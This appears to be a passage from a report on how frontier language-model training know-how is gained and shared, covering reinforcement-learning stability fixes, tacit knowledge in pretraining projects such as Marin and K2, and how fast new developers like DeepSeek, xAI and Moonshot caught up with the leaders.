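If every answer to a problem gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The DAPO recipe discards such problems and samples others until the batch is full. Microsoft AI tries to avoid generating the unnecessary answers. It first generates 16 answers and continues only if 5% to 80% of them are correct, which means 1 to 12 answers. It then generates the full group of 128 and keeps the problem if 10% to 80% of those are correct. The first check can reject useful problems, because a model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 19% chance of getting all 16 answers wrong.

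When a model rarely matches a problem's official answer, the problem may be very hard or the official answer may be wrong. For problems its strongest model seldom got right, Microsoft AI showed a judge model the official answer and the answer its own model gave most often, in random order. It dropped the problem if the judge preferred the model's answer.

Reasoning models tend to write longer answers as they learn, and the original GRPO formula handles length badly. It averages over the tokens within each answer before averaging over answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore only weakly discourages each token of a long wrong answer. The DAPO recipe counts all tokens equally. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) explains that DAPO also adds a term to the score that discourages overlong answers.

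Microsoft AI makes its length penalty depend on difficulty:

penalty = 0.25 × (share of answers that are correct) × (length / maximum length).

An answer of maximum length loses 0.2 points on a problem that the model solves 80% of the time, but only 0.025 on one it solves 10% of the time. The team first limited answers to about 8,000 tokens, then doubled the limit in stages to 128,000 and removed the length penalty at the last stage. As answers got longer, those to hard problems took the longest to write and reached the trainer after the model had already changed a great deal. The team discarded any answer written more than eight model versions earlier and slightly lowered the learning rate.

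The team also needed a way to recover from collapses, because earlier checkpoints were often already damaged. It trained an undamaged model to imitate around a million successful answers from the failed run, then resumed reinforcement learning from there. Using answers from early in the run set the model back, while using only the final checkpoint's answers made later learning worse, perhaps because those answers were too alike.

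### Two programs, one model

Many of these collapses began with rounding. Developers use one program to write answers quickly and another to calculate gradients. In Microsoft's largest reinforcement learning job, 4,096 of 4,864 chips wrote answers and 768 did the training. Both programs load the same parameters, but one generates tokens in sequence while the other processes a finished answer all at once. They add numbers in different orders, round differently and arrive at slightly different probabilities. For a given token, the mismatch ratio is

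k = p_train / p_infer,

the probability from the training software divided by the probability from the software that wrote the answer. If they agreed exactly, k would always be 1.

The ratio for a whole answer is the product of its tokens' ratios, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Suppose each ln k is an independent error with a typical size of 0.01. Errors of opposite sign partly cancel, and the typical sum over 10,000 tokens is

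0.01 × √10,000 = 1.

The two programs' probabilities for the answer then typically differ by a factor of e, about 2.7, in either direction. Over 128,000 tokens, the factor is about 36.

Errors that all have the same sign are far worse. When Microsoft AI generates answers, it samples only from the most likely tokens that together have a probability of 97%, then scales their probabilities up to total 100%. If the training software uses the whole vocabulary, the probability it computes for each token can be up to 3% lower. Over 10,000 tokens, ln k could add up to about −300. Microsoft's runs diverged within a few steps until the team recorded which tokens the generation software had excluded and excluded them in training too.

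The mismatch matters because the gradient is supposed to improve the model that wrote the answers, but the training software calculates it for a slightly different one. Until recently, it was hard to show that the mismatch caused collapses, because bad settings or faulty rewards can produce much the same symptoms. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested this directly by comparing vLLM, a standard program for generating answers, with VeXact, a program built for the study that uses exactly the same arithmetic as the training software.

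With a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the vLLM run improved until step 280 and then deteriorated. Its score on a mathematics competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067, whereas the VeXact run reached 0.534. The two runs were otherwise the same, so this is strong evidence that the mismatch alone can ruin a run. The experiments covered only mathematics and models far smaller than the largest in use, but runs of a 1.7-billion-parameter model with three random seeds gave a similar result.

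VeXact's developers also tested two standard ways to obtain π_old. One is to have the training software recalculate it, which treats the answers as if the training software's version of the model had written them. In the smaller model, this lowered the training reward from 0.87 to about 0.40 within 650 steps, and the reward later fell almost to zero. The other is to take π_old from the program that wrote the answers. The reward still dropped to about 0.4, because the updates improved the training software's version of the model more reliably than the version that writes answers. In a short test, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to the one their advantages indicated, compared with none under VeXact.

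### Competing explanations and cures

Qi and colleagues, at Sea AI Lab and the National University of Singapore, attribute the mismatch between the training and inference programs to the number format. Most developers use bfloat16. FP16 also uses 16 bits but spaces numbers near 1 eight times as finely, so small differences between the programs are less likely to grow. However, it cannot represent very large or very small numbers. Training software handles this by multiplying the loss by a large factor before calculating gradients, then dividing the gradients by the same factor. Switching both programs to FP16 made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller.

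To test whether using FP16 instead of bfloat16 helped, Qi and colleagues selected 1,460 mathematics problems that a small model already solved in 20% to 80% of attempts. A sound method should eventually solve nearly all of them. Most methods collapsed with bfloat16, but with FP16 even a basic method reached 99%, and the differences between algorithms almost disappeared. FP16 also helped in a 14-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that FP16's limited range could cause trouble in extremely large models.

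The other main approach corrects the gradient instead of changing the arithmetic. This technique, called importance sampling, multiplies each answer's gradient by its total mismatch ratio, which makes the estimate correct on average. But a few very large ratios can dominate an update, so developers cap them or discard the tokens or answers that have them, which reintroduces some error.

Experiments have produced conflicting results about which version works. In Qi and colleagues' tests with bfloat16, capping the ratio token by token only delayed the collapse. Discarding whole answers with large ratios kept the run stable, but it learned slowly and stopped at 95%. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found the reverse with a 4-billion-parameter model, where only the token-by-token cap prevented collapse. Three of these researchers had helped to propose the whole-answer correction,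 so they had no obvious reason to favour this result. With VeXact as a reference, a combination of both corrections came closest to training without any mismatch. The experiments used different models, data and thresholds, and each result is based on few runs, so a developer can't safely choose a correction from the published results alone.

Zhang and colleagues also dispute the emphasis on precision. Switching to FP16 did not prevent collapse in their setup. They argue that the size of the mismatch depends on how training has changed the parameters, because the mismatch grew with gradient noise and shrank when they cut the learning rate to a tenth.

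They therefore proposed a learning-rate schedule in February 2026. In their runs, the average answer suddenly grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 at around step 100, well before the collapse. They derived a limit on the gradient error that grows with the square of the answer's length, so tripling the length could raise the error up to ninefold. Their schedule halves the learning rate after 1.8 times as long as the surge took to appear, then halves it again at the same interval until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. This stabilized both models they tested. The factor of 1.8 comes from experience with those models, and the theory doesn't predict it.

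Mixture-of-experts models have an additional source of error: a tiny rounding difference can make the generation and training programs send the same token to different experts. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared a mixture-of-experts model with an ordinary one. Rounding explained the differences between the programs in the ordinary model and most of those in the mixture-of-experts model. But the mixture-of-experts model also had many more extreme differences, which increased with the number of layers where the programs chose different experts. Routing replay addresses this by recording the experts chosen while the model writes an answer and making the training program use the same ones.

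Yu and colleagues also explain why a single cap treats tokens unevenly. They measure the disagreement by how much the two programs' odds for the token differ. If that difference is a factor of s, then

k = p + (1 − p) · s,

where p is the training software's probability. With s = 2, k is 1.5 for a token with p = 0.5 but only 1.01 for one with p = 0.99. A fixed cap on k therefore acts mostly on tokens about which the model is unsure. Their correction caps s instead, and it had the best average score among the methods they compared on three mixture-of-experts models. It also depended on a small detail. For near-certain tokens, the cap on k came so close to 1 that it mainly reacted to rounding in the stored probabilities. Without a minimum width for the cap, the average score fell from 34.8% to 29.0%.

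These explanations can fit together. Rounding creates the disagreement, expert selection and long answers enlarge it, and large updates may move the parameters to places where it grows faster. But precision can't be the whole explanation, since Microsoft AI trained a trillion-parameter model for thousands of steps with bfloat16 in both programs, routing replay and an almost constant learning rate. The VeXact results support removing the mismatch at its source where possible. Exact agreement slows generation because it requires a fixed order of calculation, but developers have begun to write faster software for this.

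### Predicting the value of more compute

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, wanted to know which recipes would still improve with more compute. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mainly on a model with 8 billion parameters, and measured the share of correct answers on 1,000 mathematics problems that they kept out of training. They fitted this curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

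C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. If B is 2, the model has made 80% of the possible gain when C reaches twice C_mid, and 94% when C reaches four times C_mid.

This lets a developer tell a faster recipe from one with a higher ceiling, whereas a developer comparing early scores can mistake one for the other. Khatri and colleagues first tried changes on a basic version of GRPO with asymmetric clipping and carried some of the successful ones into later tests. They separately varied the scale of training.

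| Change | Effect on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| Write answers continuously instead of in separate rounds | Much faster, with a similar ceiling |
| Use 32-bit numbers in the output head | Ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Replace DAPO's objective with one called CISPO | Much higher ceiling |
| Leave out problems whose answers all score the same | Higher ceiling |
| Retire problems once the model solves 90% of attempts | Higher ceiling |
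| Change how advantages are divided by their spread | Little difference |
| Allow about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Slower at first, with a higher ceiling |
| Use larger batches | Slower at first, with a higher ceiling |

When a token passes the clipping limit, GRPO stops learning from it, while CISPO caps its weight and keeps learning from it.

The researchers then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed them one at a time. This time, most versions reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. Even going back to DAPO's objective hardly changed the ceiling. Using 32-bit numbers in the output head made little difference in the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped in a larger mixture-of-experts model. Many of the tricks apparently solve overlapping problems, so whether one raises the ceiling depends on which others are already present.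 The paper's final classification therefore lists several choices as affecting mostly speed, although they had raised the ceiling in the first round.

To test the predictions, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, then continued the run to 100,000. The later results closely followed the curve. Three repeated runs of ScaleRL gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so smaller differences between recipes may be due to chance.

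The ceiling is hard to estimate early. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this curve with a simpler rule, in which the score rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. Both fitted the data almost perfectly because the curve flattens only late in training. Their long-run predictions differ, and the simpler rule must eventually fail because a score can't exceed 100%. Predictions up to about twice the compute were reliable in mathematics but less so in coding and planning.

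### How far the folklore has become procedure

Reinforcement learning is much less codified than pretraining. Microsoft AI extrapolated some pretraining results to about a thousand times the compute, while researchers have checked most reinforcement learning predictions at only twice the compute. Published experiments are also small by frontier standards. Khatri and colleagues' 100,000-GPU-hour run would take less than a day on as many chips as Microsoft's largest job used, ignoring differences between the chips.

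Published settings also vary too much to be combined freely. DAPO's upper clipping limit of 1.28 and Microsoft's range of 2.5 to 5 both worked, but in different recipes. None of these studies gives a rule, like muP for pretraining, for carrying a clipping limit or learning rate from a small model to a large one.

Some of the folklore may be unnecessary, however. According to Khatri and colleagues, the minimal recipe in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) beat both GRPO and DAPO on small models. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the choice of algorithm mattered a great deal with bfloat16 but hardly at all with FP16. Engineers who compared algorithms before they understood the mismatch may have been learning which ones best tolerated rounding errors. As Microsoft AI improved its software and algorithms, it needed fewer restarts after collapses, so some of the skill of rescuing runs became less necessary.

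## Which training knowledge is secret, unrecorded or hard to put into words

A newcomer who lacks a piece of know-how may need a published file, a better manual or an experienced colleague, depending on why it is missing. Collins devised his five classes of tacit knowledge for laboratory physics, but they also fit model training, though loosely in places.

### Five reasons why know-how is missing

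Secret knowledge is the easiest kind to identify, because developers often say they are withholding it. Microsoft AI describes at length how it cleaned and weighted its corpus, but withholds the full list of datasets and suppliers for "privacy, legal, safety, and competitive reasons". Competition is only one reason for the secrecy. The company also buys some data under confidentiality terms, and it keeps its tests private to stop them leaking into training data.

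Shuffling shows how people can omit a detail because it seems too minor to mention, which Collins calls mismatched salience. A report may say only that the developers shuffled the data. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, used a shortcut that needs almost no memory. To choose the item for position x from a dataset of N items, its program calculated

p(x) = (a · x + b) mod N,

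where mod N means the remainder after division by N. If a and N have no common factor, every item comes up exactly once, as it would in a proper shuffle. But suppose N is a million, a is 3 and b is 0. The first thousand positions then get items 0, 3, 6 and so on up to 2,997, which all lie close together in the file. If neighbouring items are alike, the batch has little variety. Near the end of a run with 32 billion parameters, Marin's training loss suddenly moved to a new level, while the loss on held-out text stayed the same. The team inferred that the data had shifted, although nobody had changed the mixture, and switched to a method that scatters the items more thoroughly.

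Ostensive knowledge is easier to show than to describe. Knowing what makes a document good training text is plausibly an example. People at Microsoft AI labelled documents by hand and used the labels to train programs that sort the rest of the corpus. The labelled documents convey the standard without anyone defining it. A rival could learn the standard from them, but not from a statement that the team had removed low-quality pages.

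Some training knowledge is unrecognized. Users of muP, a set of rules for carrying settings from small models to large ones, copied the whole set for years before Kalra and Barkeshli found that nearly all the benefit came from the learning rate of the embeddings. A configuration file can pass on such knowledge without a laboratory visit, because whoever copies the file also copies the settings whose importance nobody has noticed. Developers often copy one another. According to Hugging Face, Alibaba's first Qwen models started from the architecture of Meta's Llama. The K2 team in turn gave three of its models the depth, width and attention layout of later Qwen models.

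Convincing cases of uncognized knowledge, meaning skills that people have but cannot explain, are harder to find. Choosing which experiments to run comes closest. Hugging Face advises teams to ask whether a change will help their intended use or improve training. The valuable skill is predicting the answer before running the test. Experienced people may not know how they do this, though perhaps nobody has pressed them to explain.

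### What different kinds of disclosure leave out

*Puro-2B* (2026), a report on a small model trained on consumer graphics cards for about $5,000, distinguishes models released only as weights (their trained parameters) from "open-recipe" models. Developers of open-recipe models, such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo family, also release the code, detailed settings, and the training data or a way to rebuild it.

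| Disclosure | What an outsider could reproduce | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and an ordinary report (Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3) | The architecture and the finished model's answers | The exact data, their order and the full state of the training program |
| Detailed report (Microsoft AI) | The architecture, optimizer settings and methods of comparing recipes | The corpus and private tests |
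| Retrospective (Hugging Face) | SmolLM3's data mixture and settings, and the diagnosis of several faults | Whatever the writers left out of the story |
| Development in public (Marin) | The data, code and settings, including failed attempts | Private advice, and accidents that the code doesn't show |
| Full release (OLMo, K2-Horizon) | Much of the pretraining, with logs and checkpoints to compare against | Reasons that nobody wrote down; for K2-Horizon, also ready-made data for the later stages |

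Rivals learn from even an ordinary report that a result is possible. Collins quotes a physicist who said the helium-neon laser took so much patience to start that nobody would have believed in it without knowing it worked. Similarly, a team that knows what score a model of a given size can reach has a reason to keep trying after several failures.

Microsoft's 109-page report lets outsiders copy much of its method but not check the results. They could build the same ladder of models and search for a data mixture in the same way. But the search minimizes a score that Microsoft calculates from private texts and scales against an in-house reference model. Outsiders would have to choose their own texts and might end up with a different mixture. The published settings may also suit Microsoft's corpus better than theirs.

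Hugging Face's guide describes more failures, but its writers say they chose to tell "an organized story" instead of listing everything they did. Hindsight can also make decisions look better founded than they were. In a log that Marin published while its 32-billion-parameter model was still training, an engineer described a spike after which the loss stayed too high, and added, "I dunno why." The later retrospective traces the instability to the attention layers. This is probably right, since changing those layers stopped the spikes, but the log also shows how little the team knew when it had to act. Marin warns that the retrospective on its earlier 8-billion-parameter model may contain small errors because the team wrote it after the run.

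*Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025) describes Marin as an "open lab" that publishes its experiments and logs as well as its code and data. Marin's list of *Selected Experiment Reports* gives short conclusions, for example that z-loss can control exploding logits late in training. A newcomer can look these up without knowing anyone on the team.

Published code may still differ from the code that ran. Marin's developers accidentally trained an early version of their 32-billion-parameter model on test questions from GSM8K, a school mathematics test. They had corrected the program that prepared the data, but the computing cluster still held a copy from before the correction. Anyone running the corrected program would have trained on different text. The leak seems to have lowered the model's score, to about 22 points below the weakest rival model, because the leaked questions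 were formatted differently from the standard test. The team found the mistake because of this unexpectedly low score.

The K2 team released 380 checkpoints and 17 code repositories with *K2-Horizon* and explained some of its decisions. The team first planned to train its largest model with batches of 67 million tokens, close to the size DeepSeek had used, then tested scaled-down versions of the plan on small models of three widths. Halving the batch lowered the training loss by 2.7% to 5.1%, but the loss on held-out text fell by only 1.1% and 0.4% at two widths and rose by 0.1% at the third. The team halved the batch anyway, and the final setting alone would not show how close the decision had been.

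The K2 team's counts of spikes and rollbacks resemble the record of difficulty that Collins wanted physicists to publish. However, a log shows how far an engineer rolled back and may not show why.

### Attempts to build a model from published material

OpenAI published a description of GPT-3 in 2020 but kept the model closed. Hugging Face then organized an effort to train an open version, called BLOOM. Dozens of contributors spent a year building the software, tokenizer and corpus, and they trained a model with about 175 billion parameters, the same size as GPT-3. This shows that outsiders could train a model that large without OpenAI's code or data, but not that they recovered OpenAI's recipe, since models of the same size can differ greatly in quality. Hugging Face and its partners later built StarCoder to reproduce Codex, OpenAI's programming model. They concluded that they could have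 trained it for longer, and applied that lesson to StarCoder2.

Marin's 32-billion-parameter model copied the dimensions of OLMo 2 32B but used its own data mixture and a Llama 3-style architecture. In Marin's own evaluation, the finished model averaged 65.2% over 19 tests, against 63.2% for OLMo 2, and scored higher on 14 of them. Qwen 2.5, whose data mixture is not public, averaged 68.1%. A fairly small open project could therefore match a public predecessor, but the result doesn't prove that documents alone were enough, because Marin's team had already trained an 8-billion-parameter model and one of its safeguards came from a tip by Luca Soldaini, who had worked on OLMo.

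The run also nearly failed, though not because of secrecy. The team had left out query-key normalization, which limits attention scores, even though it knew that OLMo's developers, Google DeepMind and others had reported that the technique helps prevent spikes. But the team's own 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial run had been stable without it, and Meta seemed to have trained larger Llama 3 models without it too.

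This time the loss spiked often. Engineers lowered the gradient-norm limit from 1 to 0.2, then shrank or skipped unusually large updates, but the spikes continued. After 80,000 steps and about 2.7 trillion tokens, they could no longer keep the run stable. Rebuilding the optimizer's state helped for only a few thousand steps. Switching to the Muon optimizer looked promising until the loss began to climb. Finally, the team added query-key normalization to the partly trained model. The loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens and the spikes disappeared.

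Outsiders have also reproduced narrower results. Porian and colleagues had enough detail to recreate Kaplan's scaling law before they worked out what was wrong with it. *Puro-2B* reports that small open-recipe models such as SmolLM3 match or beat several comparable closed-recipe models on some tests. These projects show that published material can support good models. They differ from a strict reproduction, in which a second team would use the original data, code and settings and check whether it gets the same loss curve.

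### Missing records or missing judgement?

Many documented cases suggest that most of the gap consists of secrets and missing records. Once a team had diagnosed a fault, it could usually state the remedy in a sentence: normalize the queries and keys, use a better shuffle, or add each GPU's number to the random seed. Other folklore became formulas when somebody had a reason to study it, and separate teams sometimes found similar ones. The K2 team found that the best learning rate falls roughly as N^(−0.5), where N is the number of parameters, if the amount of training text grows in proportion to N. The formula Zhou and colleagues fitted to different models gives N^(−0.57) under the same condition. Doubling both the model and the text therefore lowers the rate by 29% under the first formula and 33% under the second. Such close agreement suggests that experiments can replace much of the experience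 once needed to choose a learning rate.

However, written sources make this view look stronger than it is. People can publish only what they can put into words, and they have little to write about a failure they never understood. Definitions can introduce the same bias. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026), a study of automated paper reproduction, counts a decision as tacit if the paper being reproduced doesn't specify it but related code, trial runs or other people's implementations can reveal it. This definition excludes knowledge that nobody can recover in these ways.

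The opposing view is that every formula creates a new need for judgement about when to apply it. Marin's spikes are good evidence for this. The team knew about the remedy, which was public, but had to decide whether its own model needed it, and both smaller and larger trial runs had suggested that it did not.

The K2 team had a similar experience with an earlier model, described in *K2-V2*. In tests with 257 million parameters, lowering the learning rate to zero gave a loss of 2.815, while stopping at a tenth of the peak gave 2.845, so the team planned to lower it to zero in the main run. But once the rate fell below 1% of its peak, engineers judged that the loss and the parameter norm had gone "stale" and changed the schedule to stop at 1%. Microsoft AI stopped at 10% for a different reason, and the K2 team later kept the rate constant through most of its pretraining runs. Each team could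 explain its choice, but a newcomer would still have to decide which team's reasons applied.

Some of these judgements can become rules. A team that has read Marin's account can include query-key normalization from the start without having to predict whether it will be necessary. But new architectures and optimizers raise new questions, so developers may still need judgement even as they settle the old ones. Hugging Face describes training as learning by doing, which could mean that teams that train often develop intuition, or that they accumulate records others could use if they had access to them.

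In pretraining, outsiders today probably lack data and records more than they lack tacit judgement, since small teams with access to data and records have done well. The case that tacit judgement will continue to matter is strongest where a team must decide whether an old result applies to a new design.

An experiment could separate the two explanations. Competent engineers who had never trained a large model could try to reproduce K2-Horizon's smallest model using only the published material. Pretraining it again would take roughly 20,000 GPU-hours, assuming each GPU performs 400 trillion operations per second. Because repeating a run requires few decisions, they should then train a model with a different architecture, while an experienced team does the same with the same documents and computing budget. If the newcomers reproduced the first model but did much worse than the experienced team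 on the second, experience would have supplied something the documents did not. The experiment would need several teams of each kind, because one bad run could be chance.

A much cheaper test would be to ask experienced engineers and newcomers who have read the same records to predict the result of each ablation before it runs. Marin accidentally ran an uncontrolled version of this when it published a loss curve with spikes. Some outsiders said the run was doomed and others found the spikes acceptable, while people the team trusted said privately that it was probably fine. The run later became unstable, but Marin's account doesn't link the predictions to the forecasters' experience, so we can't tell whether the experts judged the curve better than anyone else.

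## How quickly new developers learned to train frontier models

Since 2023, several new companies have provided a rough natural experiment by setting out to train models as good as the best available. Their release dates show how long an organisation needs to learn the job. But nobody controlled whom they hired, what they read or how many chips they bought, so the dates alone can't show how they learned it.

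### Four entrants

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into a common scale, which can be used to judge when a newcomer came close to the frontier. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. A newcomer's lag is the age of the newest record-setting model that its own model beats or comes within one point of. For example, DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.7 when it was released in January 2025. That was three points below the record of 142.7, held by OpenAI's o1, but above the score of the previous record-holder, o1-mini, which was four months old. R1's lag was therefore four months.

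Epoch AI used a similar measure to compare Chinese and American models from 2023 to late 2025 and found that the Chinese models lagged by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. In the table, a developer counts as near the frontier from its first rated model with a lag of seven months or less. The numbers in brackets are months since the company's founding.

| Developer | Founded | Earlier experience | First large model | First rated model near the frontier | Operations in one training run |
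|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | March 2023 | Founders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories | Grok-1, November 2023 (8) | Grok-2, December 2024 version (21) | 3.5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 3) |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | Engineers from a hedge fund and young graduates of Chinese universities | DeepSeek Coder, November 2023 (4) | V3, December 2024 (17) | 3.4 × 10²⁴ (V3) |
| Moonshot AI | March 2023 | A founder who had done research at Google and Meta | The model behind the Kimi chatbot, October 2023 (7) | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 (32) | 4.2 × 10²⁴ (K2 Thinking) |
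| Microsoft AI | March 2024 | Leaders and staff from Inflection AI | MAI-1-preview, August 2025 (17) | None rated; MAI-Thinking-1 came out in June 2026 (27) | About 7 × 10²⁴ (MAI-Base-1) |

The three rated entrants needed between 17 and 32 months. These intervals are approximate, partly because Epoch hasn't rated every model. Grok-2 first came out in August 2024, but Epoch rates only the December version, and it rates none of Moonshot's models from before July 2025. Counting from the founding date also makes DeepSeek look faster than it was, because High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, had already spent years running large GPU clusters.

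How far Microsoft AI trailed the frontier is less clear. If The Decoder was right that MAI-Thinking-1 was roughly level with DeepSeek's V3.2, the model lagged by about a year. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) claims that it matched Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old, on one set of software engineering tasks. Until October 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI limited its freedom to pursue the most advanced AI by itself.

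The last column shows that the companies used very different amounts of computation. The figures are Epoch's estimates, except for Microsoft's, which assumes six operations per active parameter for each training token. Grok 3 took about 100 times as much computation as DeepSeek's V3, yet it scored 139.1, only two points more than the version of V3 that DeepSeek released in March 2025. Epoch thinks Grok 3 was probably inefficient for its size. A newcomer with enough chips can apparently make up for mediocre training methods, so getting near the frontier doesn't prove that its engineers knew everything their rivals did.

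### How far behind the followers stay

A developer's lag behind the leaders can be shorter than the time it took to learn to train frontier models. DeepSeek needed 17 months to come near the frontier, and its models have since lagged by roughly four to eight months. To keep a constant lag, a developer must improve as fast as the leaders, which since September 2024 has meant about 14 points a year. The lag also depends on computing power and on how often the developer releases a model.

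| Model | Released | Score | Record at the time | Newest record-holder it matched | Lag, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 129.0 | 130.0 | GPT-4o | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 142.7 | o1-mini | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | April 2025 | 133.0 | 144.6 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 146.9 | 147.5 | o3-pro | 1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 146.1 | 150.3 | o3 | 7 |
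| Muse Spark (Meta) | April 2026 | 152.6 | 158.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 157.3 | 162.5 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | August 2026 | 156.2 | 162.5 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | August 2026 | 155.2 | 162.5 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 8 |

xAI drew level with the leaders in July 2025 and was six months behind a year later, so having the know-how once doesn't keep a company at the frontier.

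A difference of a month or two in this table means little. Epoch AI revises its scores as test results come in, and Muse Spark's score fell from 155.1 in the May 2026 edition to 152.6 in the September edition, which alone changed its lag from two months to nearly five. The lag also depends on how catching up is defined. Epoch compared open models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones from January to May 2026 and found an average lag of four months. It counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of random resamplings of the test results. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

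The true lag is probably longer because, according to Epoch, open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and leading companies don't always release their best models. Moonshot's results for Kimi K3 suggest how much a developer's choice of tests can favor its own model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. On Epoch's index, however, Opus 4.8 is very slightly ahead.

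Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, approximated the time needed to copy a breakthrough by taking the first closed model of each new kind and measuring how long an open model took to match it on tests suited to that kind. Matching o1-preview, the first reasoning model, took 8.5 months. For models that carry out long tasks with tools, it took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2. The team describes the time as halving from one generation to the next, but the later times are 56% and 71% of the earlier one, and the result depends on which models and tests the team chose.

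A few months is still fast, given that a training run alone can take three. But many followers were already pursuing the same idea when the leader's model came out, so working out the method may have taken them longer than the remaining weeks. Release dates also understate the leaders' advantage. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, so a rival that matched it soon after release was still more than seven months behind in its ability to train such a model.

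### Hiring people who have done it before

New developers most obviously gain know-how through experienced staff. xAI was a new company, but its founders included two people who had helped formalize parts of model training. Greg Yang had introduced muP, and Jimmy Ba was one of the two inventors of the Adam optimizer.

Microsoft AI started in much the same way. Microsoft created it in March 2024 by hiring two of Inflection's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its staff. Inflection had already trained its own large language models. Microsoft AI took 27 months to produce MAI-Thinking-1, which therefore shows how long an experienced group needed to build a new organisation and its software, not how long beginners would need to learn.

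Employers seem to pay for experience. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, though a high salary can reward talent as well as know-how. In 2025, xAI sued a former engineer whom it accused of taking trade secrets to OpenAI, then sued OpenAI, which denied wrongdoing. Such lawsuits show that companies think departing staff can take valuable knowledge with them, but they concern secrets and provide little evidence about tacit judgement.

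Interconnects' essay *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* draws on private conversations with leaders at AI laboratories. It accepts that some knowledge will stay with individuals because "the best employees" hold so much of it, and it advises companies to keep the core training team small and, where possible, in one room. This resembles how physicists learned from one another to build the TEA laser, but the advice is a practitioner's opinion, and the essay doesn't test what people learn by sitting together.

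DeepSeek is the main exception. It recruited mostly from Chinese universities, and few of its staff had worked at a leading American laboratory, yet it came near the frontier sooner than xAI or Moonshot. Hiring veterans of the leading companies therefore can't be the only way to get near the frontier, even if it helps.

### Copying recipes and software

Newcomers also start from models that others have described. Hugging Face reports that Moonshot based Kimi K2 on DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts architecture and trained it with Nvidia's Megatron-LM. Z.ai used another open program, DeepSpeed, for its GLM models. Such software contains solutions to problems that its users may never have encountered. K2 came out less than seven months after V3 and needed slightly less computation.

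Repeating a documented training method takes far fewer people than developing one. More than 20 people at the Allen Institute for AI worked from July to November 2024 on Tülu 3, an openly documented method for the later stages of training, and evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints. Interconnects estimates that two to four engineers could now apply the same approach, and that advancing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. If these estimates are roughly right, most of the effort went into finding out what worked.

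Developers can sometimes catch up without full instructions. Epoch points out that a small academic group came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein structure predictor, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Several companies also produced reasoning models within months of o1, although OpenAI had not published its method. They could do this because they already knew how to train models. An experienced team can learn which direction to take from a description that might be useless to beginners.

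Developers that copy still need to run experiments, and MiniMax and Z.ai still use far more computation on these than on final runs. Epoch also doubts that copying narrows the gap with the leading developers much, because those developers can read open papers too.

### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation is a different kind of shortcut, in which a developer trains its model to imitate answers collected from a stronger one. In 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have obtained as many as 100 billion tokens from Claude, whereas about four billion are enough to transfer much of R1's reasoning ability to another model. The accusation comes from a competitor and Epoch's figure is an outside estimate, and neither shows how much any distillation improved the accused companies' models.

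Distillation clearly works. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's answers, the Qwen model scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition where R1 scored 79.8%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained the same way scored 28.9%. From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch weakly guesses that distillation can reduce the computation needed several-fold, but not the tenfold needed to make up for the leaders' advantage.

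Distillation makes it harder to infer a developer's know-how from its model's scores. The student model acquires abilities, but the engineers who trained it don't learn how the teacher's developer produced them. They still have to pretrain a model, keep the run stable and find bugs. If distillation adds five points to a model's score, the company looks about four months closer to the frontier, even though its engineers know no more about those tasks.

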